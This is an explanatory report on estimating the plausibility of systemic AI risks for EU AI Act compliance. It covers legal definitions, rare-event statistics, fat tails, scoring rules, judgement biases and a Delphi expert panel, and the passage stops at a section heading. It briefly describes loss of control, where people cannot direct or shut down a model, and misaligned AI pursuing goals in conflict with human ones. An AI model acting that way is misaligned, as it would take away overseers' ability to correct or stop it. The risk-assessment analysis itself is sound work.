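# Judging How Plausible Systemic Risks from AI Are: Methods, Evidence and Use in EU Policy

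## What a systemic risk is and what it means to call one plausible

In European Union law, a systemic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a large-scale harm that could follow from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it promise to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimates can be probability distributions, scores or descriptions in words, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the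 Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology.

Most of these harms have never happened at full scale. Nobody has caused an epidemic with a pathogen that an AI model helped to design, so a developer cannot look up how often this occurs. The developer must still state in writing how likely it is, and officials at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, must decide whether to believe it.

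### What the law counts as systemic

The legal definition is point 65 in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions. It has several parts, and a risk must meet all of them.

The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as those models improve. An ability that set a model apart in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. On a strict reading, the risks that come with it then no longer meet the definition, even if the harm has grown.

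The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, or because of harm, whether it has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable", to people's fundamental rights, to public security, health or safety, or to society at large. The words "reasonably foreseeable" cover harms that nobody has observed, provided there are good reasons to expect them. "Plausible" means roughly the same thing, though the definition does not use that word.

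Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw in a widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once.

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before lawyers working on AI did, and meant something different by it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the older meaning through the bank runs of the 1930s and the 2008 financial crisis. They quote a standard definition by the banking scholars Kaufman and Scott: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The mechanism is important here. One bank fails, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, depositors elsewhere panic, and the losses spread.

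A risk can be systemic in one of these two senses without being systemic in the other. Suppose one person uses an advanced model to prepare a chemical attack. No chain of institutions fails, yet the AI Act's definition is plainly meant to cover such cases. Now suppose many banks adopt modest models with similar training data, and all the models recommend selling on the same afternoon. This is a textbook systemic risk in finance, but the Act's definition may not cover it, because it is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act's definition is too narrow, and they point out that discrimination and false output from ordinary models can also do large-scale damage. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe further cases in which harm arises only when several AI agents (programs that act with some independence)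 interact, for instance as traders in an electricity market.

These points about harm are fair, but the definition also serves to identify the firms that carry the extra duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. In a statement opening the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that chapter, they said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 companies. A definition broad enough to cover every correlated failure of every AI product would need a different set of rules.

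### Four named risks and a much longer list

The Act's definition gives criteria and leaves open which risks meet them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) narrows this down. It names four "specified systemic risks", which a developer who signs must assess in every case:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example because it makes weapons much easier for newcomers to obtain or much more destructive.
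- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

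Signatories must also consider risks beyond these four. The Code of Practice lists further examples, including risks to the environment, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, and gives six characteristics that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach. It may materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off chain reactions, cause damage that is hard to undo, or require only a handful of people to cause it. Only the chain reaction carries over from the financial meaning of systemic risk, and a risk can be systemic under the Code without it. Which risks should be among the specified ones is disputed.

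The academic literature describes many more possible systemic risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, based on 86 documents kept from 1,781 screened after a search of three databases. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The Code's four risks fall mostly within control, security, warfare, democracy and information. None of the four corresponds directly to discrimination, economic disruption or the concentration of power.

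Inclusion in this list is weak evidence that a risk is real. Uuk and colleagues state that they recorded how the literature describes each risk "without evaluating the plausibility of any of these risks or sources". Their search terms included "catastrophic risk" and "existential harm", so they were bound to find authors who worry about such things, and some of the documents had not been peer reviewed. The taxonomy is useful as a list of risks that people have thought of and that still need to be assessed.

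They also observe that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. Darius and colleagues likewise separate sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as rising polarisation on social media. For an attack on a power grid, one can estimate the chance that it happens within a year, but for a slow decline in public trust, it is more useful to estimate how large the decline is and how much of it is due to AI.

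### Three questions about any risk

The AI Act defines risk in general, at point 2 of the same article, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers have a slightly fuller account. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick that grew out of work on nuclear safety, breaks risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be if it did happen.

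Answering all three questions produces a list in which each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole list. The Act's wording covers the last two questions and assumes the first has been answered, which is easier to assume for a pressure valve than for a technology whose abilities change every few months. Kaplan and Garrick knew that no list is complete, so they allowed for a last line covering every scenario the analyst has failed to imagine. For AI, that line may account for much of the total risk.

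*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) sets out the usual way to reduce the list to one figure, which is to calculate expected risk by multiplying the probability of each event *E* by its severity and adding up the results.

Expected risk = Σ P(*E*) × s(*E*)

Multiplying probability by severity can give the same result for very different risks. An event that kills one person every year has an expected toll of one death a year, and so does an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Few governments would treat the two alike, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to the multiplication for this reason. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, since a very severe harm can be rated a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. They describe a "severity-first" alternative, in which a regulator first asks how bad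 a harm would be and assesses its probability only if the harm passes a threshold. They argue that the Act implicitly works this way. Most of their argument concerns its rules for particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police, but the Code's four specified risks fit the pattern too, because a developer must examine them however unlikely they turn out to be.

### Possible, plausible and probable

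People often use these three words as though they marked points on one scale. They answer different questions.

A scenario is possible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. Far too many harms meet this standard for a regulator to act on all of them. A scenario is plausible if its chain of causes is coherent and it has enough support to deserve attention. A judgement of probability also estimates how likely the scenario is, either as a number or at least by ranking it against others.

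It is possible, for example, that a person without scientific training could use an AI model to make and release a dangerous virus, since this would break no law of nature. To call this scenario plausible, one would want some evidence that each of its conditions holds: the model gives correct advice on laboratory work, a beginner can follow that advice, the materials can be obtained, and people with such a motive exist. To give a probability, one needs to know how many people would try, how often they would fail at each step, and how many of them would have succeeded without the model. Evidence can be good enough to call the scenario plausible but far too weak to give it a probability.

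Scenario planners, who help companies and governments prepare for several different futures, have long argued about what plausibility means. *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning*, by Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin (2014), treats plausibility and probability as separate ways of judging a scenario. A year earlier, in *Plausibility Indications in Future Scenarios*, Arnim Wiek and colleagues had proposed that a scenario is plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it something that could occur. On that view, calling a scenario plausible requires evidence that a critic can ask to see, not just a feeling that the story sounds right.

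The feeling that a scenario is plausible is a poor guide to its probability. Each added detail tends to make a story more vivid and convincing, but it also makes the story less probable, because more things have to come true. "An AI model helps someone to attack a power grid" must be at least as probable as "an AI model helps a dismissed engineer to attack a power grid during a cold winter". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in experiments in the early 1980s that people often judge the more detailed version to be more probable. A detailed, persuasive scenario can therefore help an assessor see how a harm might come about while misleading them about how likely it is.

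### What a probability refers to

A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of similar cases in which an event occurs. An engineer who says that a pump fails once in 10,000 starts has counted starts and failures. This meaning hardly applies to harms without precedent, because there are few or no similar cases to count. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects an event, given the available evidence. Someone who gives a 2 per cent chance to a catastrophic cyber-attack next year is using probability in this sense. Two well-informed people can give different figures even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

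Estimates of systemic risk are nearly always of the second kind, though frequencies can feed into them, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist may assign a probability of zero to an event that has never occurred in the data, whereas a Bayesian, who updates a prior belief as evidence comes in, will arrive at a figure above zero. They warn that this difference allows "risk hacking", in which a company that prefers the frequentist method has a reason to collect little data, because harms that nobody records are given a probability of zero. A careful frequentist would also report an upper bound, the highest rate that the data cannot exclude, which may be worryingly high for a new technology.

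Even people who agree on the meaning of probability can misunderstand each other if they have different events in mind. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. It may mean that rain fell at some point on 40 per cent of similar days in the past, or that the chance of rain is 40 per cent at any given minute, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point that day. For an AI product, they contrast the event "this interaction causes harm" with "some interaction causes harm during the year". The second probability can be large even when the first is tiny, and a company can truthfully quote whichever suits it.

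Some arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that each interaction with a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain harm, and that the interactions are independent of one another. The chance of at least one harm in *n* interactions is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one harm is about 10 per cent for 100,000 interactions and about 63 per cent for a million. For a hundred million, the expected number of harms is 100 and the chance of none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the harm is virtually certain to occur somewhere.

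The assumption of independence matters here because risks with the same average chance of harm per interaction can be very different. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance the model has a hidden flaw, that the flaw would cause harm once in 10,000 interactions, and that no harm occurs without it. The average chance of harm per interaction is again one in a million. But over a hundred million interactions, the chance of any harm is only about 1 per cent, and if harm does occur, it occurs about 10,000 times. This second case looks more like a systemic risk, because everyone uses the same model and its failures occur together.

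To be usable, an estimate therefore needs a defined period, population and minimum level of damage. It also needs to be clear whether the estimate covers every attack in which a model played some part or only those that would have failed without the model's help. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which suggests using the narrower count, though that count is much harder to make.

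Researchers and developers base such judgements on six main kinds of evidence. They survey specialists, sometimes over several rounds in which participants see each other's answers. They put precisely worded questions to forecasters, whose earlier predictions they can check against events. Risk analysts build causal models, which split the path to a harm into steps and assign a number to each. Testers run experiments to measure what AI systems can do and how much more people achieve with their help. Others collect records of real use and of incidents in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. Planners write scenarios and run exercises to find paths to harm that nobody has yet considered.

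## Why rare and unprecedented events are hard to estimate

The lack of past cases weakens all six kinds of evidence. The simplest problem is judging how much to conclude from years without a case.

### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose that people have used AI chatbots widely for four years and that no chatbot has yet contributed to a mass-casualty attack. Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives an annual rate of zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a paper on how insurers could help to assess catastrophic AI risks, uses this estimate for catastrophes already on record. It calculates the estimate's variance by dividing the estimated rate by the number of years, so with no events, both the risk and the uncertainty about it are zero. Four years is far too short a record to justify such certainty, so the paper adds imagined catastrophes, for which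 underwriters supply the rates.

The upper bound that a careful frequentist would report is more informative. If the probability is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By a common convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives, the 95 per cent upper bound, is

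1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After four years without a catastrophe, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its annual probability is about 53 per cent. At that probability, about one four-year period in twenty would pass without a catastrophe.

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives a single best estimate instead of an upper limit. After *s* events in *n* trials, his rule of succession puts the probability of an event on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial and four years have passed with no events, the probability of an event in the next year is one in six, or about 17 per cent.

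| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on annual probability | Laplace's estimate for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Laplace's 17 per cent comes more from his starting assumption than from the four years of data. The rule initially treats every annual probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which implies a 50 per cent chance that a catastrophe happens in more than half of all years, and few people would start from that assumption. The estimate also depends on when the count begins. Counting from 1956, when the research field got its name, gives seventy years without a catastrophe and an estimate of about 1.4 per cent.

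Both methods assume that every year is a draw from the same process. This is their least plausible assumption for AI, because the models, their users and the safeguards all change every year. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe starts at 0.1 per cent and rises fivefold each year. Over the first four years it is 0.1, 0.5, 2.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the chance of getting through all four without a catastrophe is 85 per cent. In the fifth year it is 62.5 per cent, which is above the 53 per cent upper limit that four years without a catastrophe seemed to establish. The growth rate in this example is invented and very steep. Better safeguards could also lower the probability, and then an estimate based on the old record would be too high. In either case, the record has to be combined with other evidence about how the risk is changing.

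The size of past harms is no more reliable a guide to future harms than their frequency. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst that can occur, a tendency the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

### The argument itself may be wrong

Where there is nothing to count, analysts often calculate a probability from theory, and the result can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated its probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

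P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* given *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. Adding the original one in a billion barely changes that, so the overall probability is about 10,000 times the report's estimate.

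An estimate that one in 1,000 papers has a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Papers can also have serious flaws and never be retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

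An argument can fail because of an arithmetic error, a wrong theory, or a model that is too narrow even though the theory behind it is right. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

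Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, began operating, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would consume the planet. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

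The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars we see. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so even if such collisions often destroyed planets, people on the remaining ones would see an unbroken record of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The same selection effect weakens any argument that human extinction must be unlikely because it has not happened yet. It hardly matters for cyber-attacks or election manipulation, because plenty of people survive to record them.

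*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. A court can take this figure as a sign that Mangano is very confident in his argument, but not as the probability of disaster, because no human argument is that reliable.

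Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument should lower an estimate as often as it raises it, but when the calculated figure is close to zero, there is almost no room to lower it. They also respond to the worry that, if every argument might be flawed, no catastrophe could ever be ruled out, even one caused by dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, they reply, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. They add that independent arguments give more assurance, since all of them would have to fail at once. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence, each covering the case in which the previous one fails.

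The weakest part of their formula is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and they admit that people have very little idea what it is. The result depends almost entirely on this guess. If it is one in 100, the risk in the example above is one in 100,000. If it is one in a million, the risk is about two in a billion, close to the report's estimate. The formula shows that a tiny calculated risk is not enough to justify confidence, but it can't give a better estimate.

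For larger probabilities, allowing for errors in the argument can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose a model of AI-assisted attacks gives a 5 per cent risk over some period and has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If the risk in that case is zero, the overall estimate falls to 4 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, the overall estimate rises to 10 per cent.

### Why a few events can dominate the total

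The calculations so far treat a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't. For most purposes, it also matters how many harmful events there are and how large each one is. Insurers often combine the two in a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. Total harm up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

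where N(*t*) is the number of events so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Expected harm per year is the average rate multiplied by the average loss. If events come once in 20 years on average and the average loss is €2 billion, expected harm is €100 million a year, even though about 95 per cent of years have no loss at all.

Carpenter and colleagues base their account of AI risk on this model. The simple form of the model assumes that losses are independent and have a finite average, but both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

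In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work within the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, consider a large group of AI agents that all run on the same underlying model. They prove that, under their assumptions, shared exposure to the model's faults keeps the group's extreme losses above a minimum that adding more agents cannot lower. They also let each event raise the chance of the next, rather than assuming that events arrive at a steady rate. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so the work shows how losses could cluster but not how often they will.

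The second assumption fails, or comes close to failing, when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail (also called a fat tail), meaning that rare, extreme events make up a large share of the total. Suppose that 99 in 100 incidents cost €1 million and the remaining one costs €10 billion. The true average is about €101 million. There is an 82 per cent chance that a record of 20 incidents contains no extreme case, and an analyst using it would then estimate the average at €1 million, roughly a hundredth of the true figure. In the other 18 per cent of cases, the record contains at least one extreme case and the estimate is €500 million or more. The estimates of many such analysts would average out to about the true figure, but each estimate would be far too low or far too high.

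In that example a long enough record would eventually give the right answer, but for some distributions no record is long enough. Many heavy tails have an exponent α, meaning that the probability that a harm exceeds size *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α). If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds only a tenth as much to the mean as the step before, so the mean is finite. If α is 1, events ten times as large are only ten times as rare. Every step then adds the same amount, and because the steps never end, the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite if α is below 1, because each step adds more than the one before.

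### The case against point forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conclude in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that forecasting a single number for such quantities is a mistake, even when the forecast later looks accurate. They argue that if α is 1 or less, the average cannot be forecast at all, because a sample average has nothing to converge to. If α is between 1 and 2, the sample average converges too slowly for anyone to have enough data, and as a cautious rule they treat anything up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. When α is about 1.13, a sample would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as 30 observations from a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Cirillo gives the same thresholds in a section he wrote for *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, so the two sources are not independent support.

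Their main example is pandemics, for which an earlier analysis by Cirillo and Taleb found an exponent below 1. Taken literally, this implies an infinite expected number of deaths, which is impossible because the number of people is finite. The true mean must therefore be finite, but it depends on pandemics with death tolls close to that limit, which hardly appear in any record. Knowing that the limit exists therefore does little to help estimate the mean.

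They also explain how heavy tails arise. When something multiplies, as an engineered virus or self-spreading malware does, a small uncertainty about its growth rate becomes a large uncertainty about the result. With continuous growth of 10 per cent a day, one infection becomes about 400 after 60 days, compared with more than 1,300 at 12 per cent.

Taleb and colleagues think that extreme risks can be analysed. They recommend studying the tail directly with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how quickly the probability of extreme events falls as their size increases. They note that the Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record, rather than for the average.

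This advice is harder to apply to AI risks. Hydrologists can estimate the tail from long series of measurements, and historians have lists of pandemics and their death tolls, but there is no comparable list of AI catastrophes. If AI makes it easier to start an epidemic, the harm will probably be heavy-tailed, like that of other epidemics, which is a good reason to distrust averages for that risk. For harmful manipulation or loss of control, any claim about the shape of the tail is a guess.

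### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about a process with thin tails can also produce an estimate with heavy tails. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) supposes that some quantity, such as growth in consumption, follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails. If economists knew the distribution's spread, they could calculate the chance of an extreme fall. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails.

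The effect is large even in an ordinary example. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an outcome five or more standard deviations below the average is about one in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is estimated from ten observations, with no prior knowledge of its size, the chance is about one in 3,700. The increase comes entirely from accounting for uncertainty about the standard deviation.

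Weitzman then assumes, as economists commonly do, that an extra euro is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Worse disasters are less likely, but the value of an extra euro to the survivors rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra euro in the future is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up almost anything today to have a little more in the worst case. He calls this the dismal theorem. He does not take the infinity literally, and removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on that amount, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

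Economists have disputed nearly every part of this argument. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepts that the choice of distribution matters but finds that the theorem needs special conditions which many uncertain situations do not meet. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra euro to rise without limit. With a limit, the result is no longer infinite, and under some numerical assumptions a thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one.

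Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some critics say that an infinite value for the first extra euro shows only that society should set aside some money, and that the best amount is still finite. Millner replies that this holds only if people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty, which is doubtful when the catastrophe may strike anyway. Others reject the heavy tails, arguing for example that a different way of expressing initial ignorance gives thin tails, or that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepts these points but thinks that modest changes to the theorem can overcome them. He finds the third group, which includes Pindyck's objection, convincing. It leaves economists to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole, which is as much an ethical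 question as a technical one.

The first half of Weitzman's argument is the most useful part for AI, and it doesn't depend on infinite values. Any estimate that treats uncertain inputs as known will make extreme outcomes look too unlikely. Millner's point about initial assumptions limits this conclusion too, because the size of the effect depends on a starting distribution that the data cannot settle.

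### Why scores barely separate small probabilities

One way to find out whose estimates deserve trust is to score them against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

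*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Even a perfect forecaster has to accept *q*(1 − *q*), because chance decides individual events. The second part is the penalty for being wrong.

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent. The forecast is too low by a factor of ten, which could easily change a decision about safeguards, but the expected penalty for this error is only 0.009², or 0.000081. A forecaster who says 40 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent is usually making a much less important mistake, but the expected penalty is 0.01, over 120 times as large.

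The logarithmic score treats the two mistakes more evenly. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. Saying 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent adds about 0.014 to the expected penalty, against 0.020 for saying 40 per cent when the truth is 50. However, a single surprise can dominate a forecaster's whole record, and anyone who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

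Changing the scoring rule does not create more evidence. Two forecasters might answer 100 independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1 per cent. One says 1 per cent every time and the other says 0.1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster does better under both scores. Checking whether events that a forecaster puts at 0.1 per cent happen about once in 1,000 times would take several thousand questions with known answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments therefore judge people mainly on more common events and have to assume that skill in forecasting those carries over to rare ones.

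Taleb and colleagues also object to the Brier score, which suits yes-or-no questions such as whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people. When death tolls have a heavy tail, most of the expected harm may come from epidemics that kill far more than that. A forecaster can answer the yes-or-no question correctly every time without knowing how far above a million the toll could go.

### How people judge small chances

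Most estimates of systemic risk depend on human judgement at some point, and people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities. Many people would describe both a one in 10,000 chance and a one in a million chance of a million deaths as "very unlikely", although the expected toll is 100 deaths in the first case and one in the second. The Code of Practice allows developers to express estimates in words, so a hundredfold difference in risk could be missing from an official report.

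In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people how likely a serious accident was at various chemical plants. Participants had trouble telling the safer plants from the more dangerous ones unless they also received detailed comparisons with more familiar risks, such as car accidents. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events and sometimes give them too much weight, so raising or lowering every estimate would not correct the bias.

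Even professionals tend to judge the more detailed version of a story more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, because the invasion gave them a reason for the break and so made the story easier to believe.

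It is easy to make the same mistake with any long path to harm. If a scenario has six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. It seems more likely than that because each step seems likely.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one path, but there may be others that nobody has written down. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how easily people overlook missing paths. They gave participants a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes removed from some copies. People who saw the shortened version should have given much more weight to "all other problems", but they gave it only slightly more. Experienced mechanics did little better.

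## Expert surveys and Delphi panels

The quickest way to get a numerical estimate for a harm that has no past cases is to ask specialists. Doing this in a structured way is called expert elicitation, and its two common forms are surveys and Delphi studies. In a survey, each person answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show them the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and they may then revise their own answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early application of the Delphi method in 1963.

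Repeated rounds can clear up disagreements caused by a misread question or by a fact that only some participants knew. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest by reputation. But the rounds cannot supply evidence that nobody on the panel has. Participants may also move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's, so a narrower spread in the last round does not make the answer more accurate.

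### A panel on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. In the study, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to weapons. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by September 2030.

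The scale defines each level in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. "Substantial" harm means, for example, 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm means up to a million deaths. Harm is "catastrophic" if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

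Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledges that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

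Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

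| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The categories do not match the four specified risks in the Code of Practice. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines two of those risks (cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm) and also includes autonomous weapons, which need not use a general-purpose model. The nearest category to loss of control is "AI misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The panel put this at about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with mitigations. All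 these figures refer to AI as a whole, so a developer could not copy them into a risk assessment for a particular model.

### Who answered and how far they agreed

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This ensured that they knew the subject, but it also favoured people who thought AI risk important enough to work on. The team invited 826 people by email or through other participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which the team could not track response rates. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

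Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had a different panel. Lack of transparency had the most self-declared experts (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34). Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, but its rating depends on a few dozen people.

The written comments show that some participants did respond to one another. One raised their rating of how responsible governments and regulators are for unequal performance "after further reflection". Another rejected the majority's view that model developers are chiefly responsible for security flaws, arguing that no system can be expected to secure itself. On questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues called a result a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median. They set no such test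 for the probability of catastrophe, where they report that experts disagreed most sharply.

The intervals in the table show only how precisely the study estimated the average for this kind of respondent, not how widely individual experts differed. They also do not account for any error that most of the panel shares.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

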